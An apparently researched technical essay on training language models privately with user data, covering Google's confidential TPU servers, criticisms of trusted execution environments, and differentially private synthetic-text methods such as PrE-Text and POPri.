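Cloud customers can already rent confidential GPUs, which extend the sealed zone to the graphics processor, and Meta runs a WhatsApp chatbot on Nvidia's version. On 9 November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented two new systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), AMD says it supplies the host processors for the 8tx and calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced in hardware.

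TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the AMD processor checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it access to protected memory. Data stays encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and the hardware isolates it while the TPU is computing. Each TPU has 216 GB of memory. Google says there is almost no loss of speed and is offering the system to companies and governments that want to fine-tune models on private data.

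The 8tx does not yet prove that large-scale private training works. Google intends it mainly for running models, with training on a smaller scale, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026). It is due to launch in 2027, according to Kitson's *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips* (2026), and TechRadar reports that Google has not published key details of the security design. But fine-tuning a model of a few billion parameters is a small job by data-centre standards, so "smaller scale" could easily include it.

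Sealed server hardware makes the computation feasible, but its faster chips don't change the number of people that differential privacy requires. McKenna and colleagues put that number at about a billion for pre-training a good 1-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning is the task for which solving the computing problem is most likely to be enough.

### Whether this is still federated learning

For its first eight years, federated learning meant that the training data stayed on the device, but in the new system the data leaves it. Google had prepared for this change in 2024, when several of its engineers proposed a new definition in *Federated Learning in Practice*. It requires a system that enables "clients to maintain full control over their data", including which programs may use the data and how those programs anonymise it. The definition doesn't specify where the computation takes place.

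The new definition has four principles: collecting as little as possible, anonymising the results, giving users transparency and control, and letting outsiders verify the whole process. Google can reasonably argue that the old design did poorly on some of them, since updates could leak what someone had typed and users had to trust the server to add noise. An encrypted upload that only a published program can open may reveal less to Google than an unprotected update did.

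A critic can answer that the four principles don't replace one protection the old rule gave, which is that a server can't leak text it never received, however badly its software fails. Under the old system, an attacker who defeated secure aggregation would have obtained the updates from the rounds under attack and would still have had to reconstruct text from them. An attacker who took the keys from the new key service could read the uploads directly, including the 17.8 million for the Japanese model. Sending raw text is hard to describe as progress on the first principle, which is to collect as little as possible.

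The name also affects what people think they have agreed to. Someone who accepted federated learning because their typing would stay on the phone might not accept the new arrangement, even if its formal guarantee is stronger. Users can still opt out, and experts, at least, can see the change in the public log.

### How far to trust the hardware

The sharpest criticism of sealed servers comes from people who work on encrypted messaging. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, and the company that carries the messages cannot. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) wrote *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, in September 2026. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the phone. When the work moves to a company's server, they doubt that a TEE solves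 the problem, and they think AI still conflicts with secure messaging.

This criticism is about chatbots and message summaries, but it also applies to keyboards, because a keyboard handles the text of an encrypted message before the messaging app encrypts it. Training adds a further risk because the trained model goes to everyone, while a summary goes back to the person who asked for it. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* warns that a model trained on private messages could expose them to other users, and argues that even differential privacy is less secure than end-to-end encryption.

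In conference slides, Knodel explains that the security of encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, while the security of a TEE depends on the design of the hardware. Both also depend on the companies that supply the hardware. Knodel recommends processing messages on the device wherever possible.

*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an earlier article by dkg for the US civil-liberties organisation ACLU, concentrates on the operator. It points to the threat from insiders at the company and to the secret key inside each chip, on which all attestation depends. Someone who extracts that key can sign false reports that make an open machine pass for a sealed one. The article calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing "shaky", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

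*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that researchers have demonstrated cheap, practical physical attacks on the sealed environments of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The attacks require access to the server itself, which rules out most outside hackers but not the operator. Daniel Genkin, who worked on two of the attacks, adds that users can't check whether a server is in a reputable data centre or in an attacker's basement.

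MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says the biggest problem with TEEs is that their hardware is difficult to audit, though it considers them for a quite different purpose. Google's public log lets anyone read the training program, but there is no equivalent for the chip.

Software can also undermine a TEE without a physical attack. A sealed program shares its processor with software that the operator controls, and that software may learn something about the data through side channels, such as the program's timing or its pattern of memory access. Daly and colleagues acknowledge known limitations in current TEEs and cite a 2026 study of side channels in confidential virtual machines, which other Google researchers helped write. They also mention side channels as a risk when a developer keeps its processing of each user's data secret.

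Programming mistakes are another weak point. The security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's sealed system before its launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy model, all of which Meta has since fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces the danger to missing checks and "unmeasured" inputs. An attestation hash covers only the software and settings that the designers chose to include, so anything the machine loads later can change its behaviour without changing the hash.

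Google's training system accepts inputs of this kind, since the operator can supply settings and other information while the program runs. Google responds that the published program, which auditors can read, determines what those inputs can do. The limit of 0.58 in the example policy works this way. This protection depends on someone reading each program and noticing any gap.

Google has a stronger method for collecting statistics, which combines TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation (Gascón and Raykova, 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*). According to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), individual data never appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the TEE, and each phone has to send only one message. An attacker would have to break both the cryptography and the hardware to expose anyone's data.

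That double protection would be hard to extend to the new training system. Secure aggregation can add up numbers that phones have already computed, but it can't turn encrypted text into gradients. The phones would have to compute the gradients themselves, which would bring back the limits on memory, speed and participation that led Google to move training to the server.

The objections are strongest for the keyboard models that Google trains today. Phones trained these models for years without uploading anyone's text, so the new system brings faster training and tighter, verifiable privacy, but also adds a dependence on hardware. Recent phones could also train adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model if their operating systems allowed it. They can't fully fine-tune one, so a developer who wants to do so on users' own text has to choose between a sealed server and an ordinary one.

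## Training large models on synthetic text shaped by private data

A third approach trains the large model on artificial text that resembles users' own text. The training program does not have to read the users' text, so the choice between a sealed server and an ordinary one does not arise. A language model on the server, the generator, writes many candidate texts, and each phone reports which are closest to the text it stores. These reports guide the generator, and the developer then trains the large model on the generator's output in a data centre.

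The phones never store or train the large model. Because the reports are differentially private, the developer can also train any number of models on the resulting text without weakening the guarantee.

### Voting for the nearest text

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method called Private Evolution, first developed for images, to text on phones. It works in rounds:

1. The server starts with public texts as candidates, at most 2,048 at a time. It turns each into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and sends the embeddings to the phones.
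2. Each phone computes embeddings of its own texts with a small model. Every private text then gives one vote to the nearest candidate.
3. The phone adds noise to its vote counts, and secure aggregation shows the server only the totals.
4. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from each total, which removes many candidates whose votes are only noise. It then draws the survivors at random, in proportion to their remaining votes.
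5. The server blanks out random words in the survivors and has a language model fill the gaps. The altered texts are the candidates for the next round.

After 11 rounds, the server pools the texts kept from every round. It then prompts LLaMA-2-7B with three of them at a time to write a similar text, generating up to two million texts.

Privacy noise distorts vote totals less than it distorts model updates, because it has one entry per candidate instead of one per parameter. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of entries. With the same clipping limit, noise multiplier and cohort, noise on 2,048 vote totals is therefore 200 times shorter than noise on an update to an 82-million-parameter model. But a vote carries much less information than a gradient, because it shows only which candidate was nearest to the private text and not how the two differ.

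### PrE-Text against training on phones

Hou and colleagues simulated 1,250 clients with eight texts each. They took three datasets from public web pages and a fourth from technical questions and answers, then trained DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of next tokens it predicted correctly. The federated and PrE-Text rows have a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1.29$.

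| Training | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text only | 69.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Public web text expanded by LLaMA | 70.2 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| Federated training with DP-FTRL | 70.3 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| PrE-Text | 71.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| Private text expanded by LLaMA, no privacy | 73.0 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 68.0 |

PrE-Text did better than federated training on all four datasets. However, the method in the second row used no private data, and it came within half a point of federated training on three of the four. Between 30 and 50% of PrE-Text's gain over public web text therefore came from LLaMA's text generation rather than the clients' data. The federated model started from plain web text, so it did not benefit from LLaMA's text. The cohort was also very small for private federated training, since Google uses at least 6,500 phones in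 every round.

PrE-Text needed far less communication and computation from the clients. In each round, a client downloaded about 3 MB and uploaded 8 KB, compared with 328 MB in each direction for DistilGPT2. The client's work took half a second per text on a server CPU, instead of three seconds. PrE-Text also ran for 11 rounds instead of 100.

The more relevant test for large models used the synthetic text to train a LoRA adapter for LLaMA-2-7B. Training on 50,000 synthetic texts at $\varepsilon = 1.29$ raised the model's accuracy from 45.8% to 52.2% on the jobs data, from 47.3% to 48.4% on microblogs and from 46.0% to 47.5% on code. Text expanded directly from the private data, without privacy protection, raised accuracy only 0.4 points more than the synthetic text did on each dataset.

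So clients can help train a 7-billion-parameter model by doing little more than comparing embeddings. It is less clear how much their data contributed, because this test did not include the comparison with expanded public text. The web pages used as private data were also publicly available, and LLaMA may already have been trained on some of them.

### POPri: training the generator on the votes

PrE-Text uses the votes only to choose examples for a prompt. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, in which the server uses them to train the generator itself. LLaMA-3-8B writes ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts. Each client scores each of the 18,000 texts by its average similarity to the client's own data, and the server receives the noisy totals.

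For each prompt, the server pairs the text with the highest score, $y_w$, with the one ranked fifth, $y_r$. It then trains an adapter for the generator with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on such pairs. The loss for a prompt $x$ is

$$-\log s\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\Psi(y_w \mid x)}{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\Psi(y_r \mid x)}{\Psi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

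where $\Psi$ gives the generator's probability for a text, $\Psi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator, $s$ is the sigmoid function and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the generator becomes more likely to write the preferred text and less likely to write the other.

Hou and colleagues found that pairing the top-ranked text with the fifth-ranked one worked better than pairing it with the last. If the lower-ranked text is nothing like the clients' data, the comparison is too easy for the model to learn much from it, while if it is the second-ranked text, noise could easily swap the two. Nearest-neighbour votes also worked badly, possibly because many prompts received no votes for any of their ten texts, which made the pairs essentially random.

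The tests used biology abstracts and parliamentary speeches published after LLaMA-3's training data ended, to avoid text the generator had seen. Each abstract or speech counted as one client. The table gives DistilGPT2's next-token accuracy in per cent, with $\varepsilon = 1$ for the three private methods.

| Training | Biology abstracts | Speeches |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.6 | 68.4 |
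| Federated training with DP-FTRL | 61.8 | 69.1 |
| Private Evolution | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| POPri | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Direct training on the real text, no privacy | 72.2 | 74.5 |

POPri closed 69% of the gap between no training and non-private training on the abstracts, and 48% on the speeches. Relaxing the privacy guarantee to $\varepsilon = 7$ changed no result by more than 0.2 points. This suggests that the generator and the limited feedback reduced the synthetic methods' accuracy more than noise did. The federated training baseline may have been poorly tuned, since it gained only about a point even with much less noise.

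POPri moves most of the computation to the server, which needed almost four GPU-hours per round. A client's computation took a hundredth of a second on a GPU, compared with 4.8 seconds for federated training. But the client's download of 18,000 embeddings is 28 MB, about the same as the adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model. POPri's main advantage over adapter training is that the phone doesn't need the base model or the memory to train it.

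Extra rounds can make the synthetic text worse. In one 20-round run, the text was closest to the real data in round 7 and then narrowed to a few clusters, probably because the generator overfit to the scores.

### Google's keyboard

The best evidence that public models can't replace private data comes from Gboard. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), Wu, Xu and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to create text for pre-training keyboard models, without any signal from phones. The model selected web pages on topics people might discuss on their phones, turned some of these into chats, and invented other chats from details such as the writer's age, the time of day and the recipient.

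A 6-million-parameter model pre-trained on the synthetic text predicted the next word correctly 14.5% of the time on real phones in the United States, compared with 11.8% after pre-training on ordinary web text. Federated training with differential privacy still raised accuracy to at least 17%, but this took about 600 rounds when the model started from the synthetic data, compared with 1,100 when it started from web text.

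Some of the gap may come from a lack of variety. The chats that PaLM invented contained only 79% of the keyboard's 30,000 words, while chats converted from web pages contained 99%. Wu and colleagues also used a model trained privately on phones to select the most realistic fifth of their data. A new model trained only on this selection reached 15.1%, better than one trained on the full set but still well below 17%.

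In *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), Google describes private training on user data as "still critical when launching these small LMs".

Google also uses small models trained on phones to improve a much larger one. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained an adapter for Gemini Nano, a model with billions of parameters, to correct typing mistakes. They had Gemini Ultra add grammatical errors to artificial messages and then try to correct them. They discarded the messages that it did not restore to the original, about 40%, and added typical typing slips to the rest, which gave them 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct text.

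To find the most realistic pairs, the researchers scored the correct text in each pair with two 8-million-parameter keyboard models. One had been trained only on public text, while the other had also been trained on phones with $\varepsilon < 10$. A text probably resembles what people type if the second model gives it a higher probability than the first does. The researchers used the results of ten earlier live tests to fit a formula for combining the scores, and kept about half of the synthetic data.

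In a live test, the new model beat the model trained on Google's older, smaller dataset by 2.5 to 7.2% on measures such as how often users accepted a correction. Most of this improvement may come from having more and better synthetic data. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the selection, the share of acceptable first suggestions rose from 69.2% to 70.5% on the older test data and fell slightly, from 86.0% to 85.8%, on the synthetic test data. The private signal therefore seems to have helped only a little.

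### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple uses a loop much like Private Evolution. In April 2025, the company said it generates artificial emails on many topics and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics data. Each device compares the embeddings with a sample of recent emails and sends back a noisy signal for the closest match. Apple learns only which artificial emails are selected most often overall. If a frequently selected email is about tennis, Apple might create a version about soccer for the next round.

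Apple was already using this method to improve email text generation in test versions of its software, and planned to extend it to email summaries for users who share analytics. Apple says the synthetic emails can be used to both train and test models. The announcement shows that the method is practical on real devices, but gives no figures for how much the summaries improved.

### Facts and languages the generator doesn't know

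Most tests of private synthetic text measure skills that the model already largely has, such as telling whether a film review is positive. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether synthetic text can teach new facts. It uses recent news and descriptions of invented creatures, and its questions cover facts supported by around 200 or more separate records. Differential privacy should not need to hide facts that so many records share. The same model writes the synthetic text and learns from it, so a stronger generator cannot pass on its own knowledge.

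Models learned much of the new knowledge from synthetic text generated without privacy protection. The best methods with differential privacy generally failed, even at $\varepsilon = 100$, which provides almost no formal protection. A model trained on text from Private Evolution did no better than guessing.

Voting plausibly explains this result. Phones can vote for a text about the right topic, but a generator that was never exposed to a fact can include it only by chance. The embedding may also be too coarse to distinguish the right version from a wrong one. Direct private training uses the fact itself, though noise may still prevent the model from learning it, as Ramesh and colleagues found with GPT-J.

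Languages raise a similar problem. Hou and colleagues give the example of a generator that writes only English and a client whose texts are all in Spanish. The client still has to score the English candidates, and may push the generator further towards text that is useless to the client's owner. Federated training avoids this problem because the client's update comes from the Spanish text itself. In Google's results, the benefit also varied by country. In India, synthetic pre-training raised next-word accuracy only from 4.4% to 5.3%, and after federated training, the live improvements were much smaller than in the United States.

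Some systems deliberately avoid rare text. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups texts with similar embeddings and keeps only groups with enough members. The method then adds noise to each group's average embedding and turns the result back into text. The output is therefore unlikely to resemble any one person's unusual message, but the method also removes unusual dialects and topics from the training data.

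### What votes can reveal

The server chooses the candidates, so it could plant some that only one person's phone would vote for. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), an audit by researchers at Meta, tested how much this would reveal about whether a known user took part. They replaced 64 of 8,192 candidates with probes written to match that user's text. With 100 participants and a theoretical limit of $\varepsilon = 1.70$, the best attack on users with ordinary text demonstrated a leak of 0.68. For artificial users whose data was random strings, the leak reached 1.11.

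Real text was harder to detect than in the worst case, but better attacks may exist. Each round of voting also adds to the privacy loss. Bao and colleagues reduce participation to two short phases, but their design requires two servers that don't share information.

Another way to use private data more fully is to train the generator on it directly. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) does this among institutions, where the well-equipped ones fine-tune the generator and the others only vote. Google Research's CTCL uses a generator with just 140 million parameters, but that is still seven times the upper end of the practical limit for training on phones. Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Google had also begun exploring synthetic data generation inside its sealed servers. A generator there could learn directly from users' text, but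 phones would again have to upload that text.
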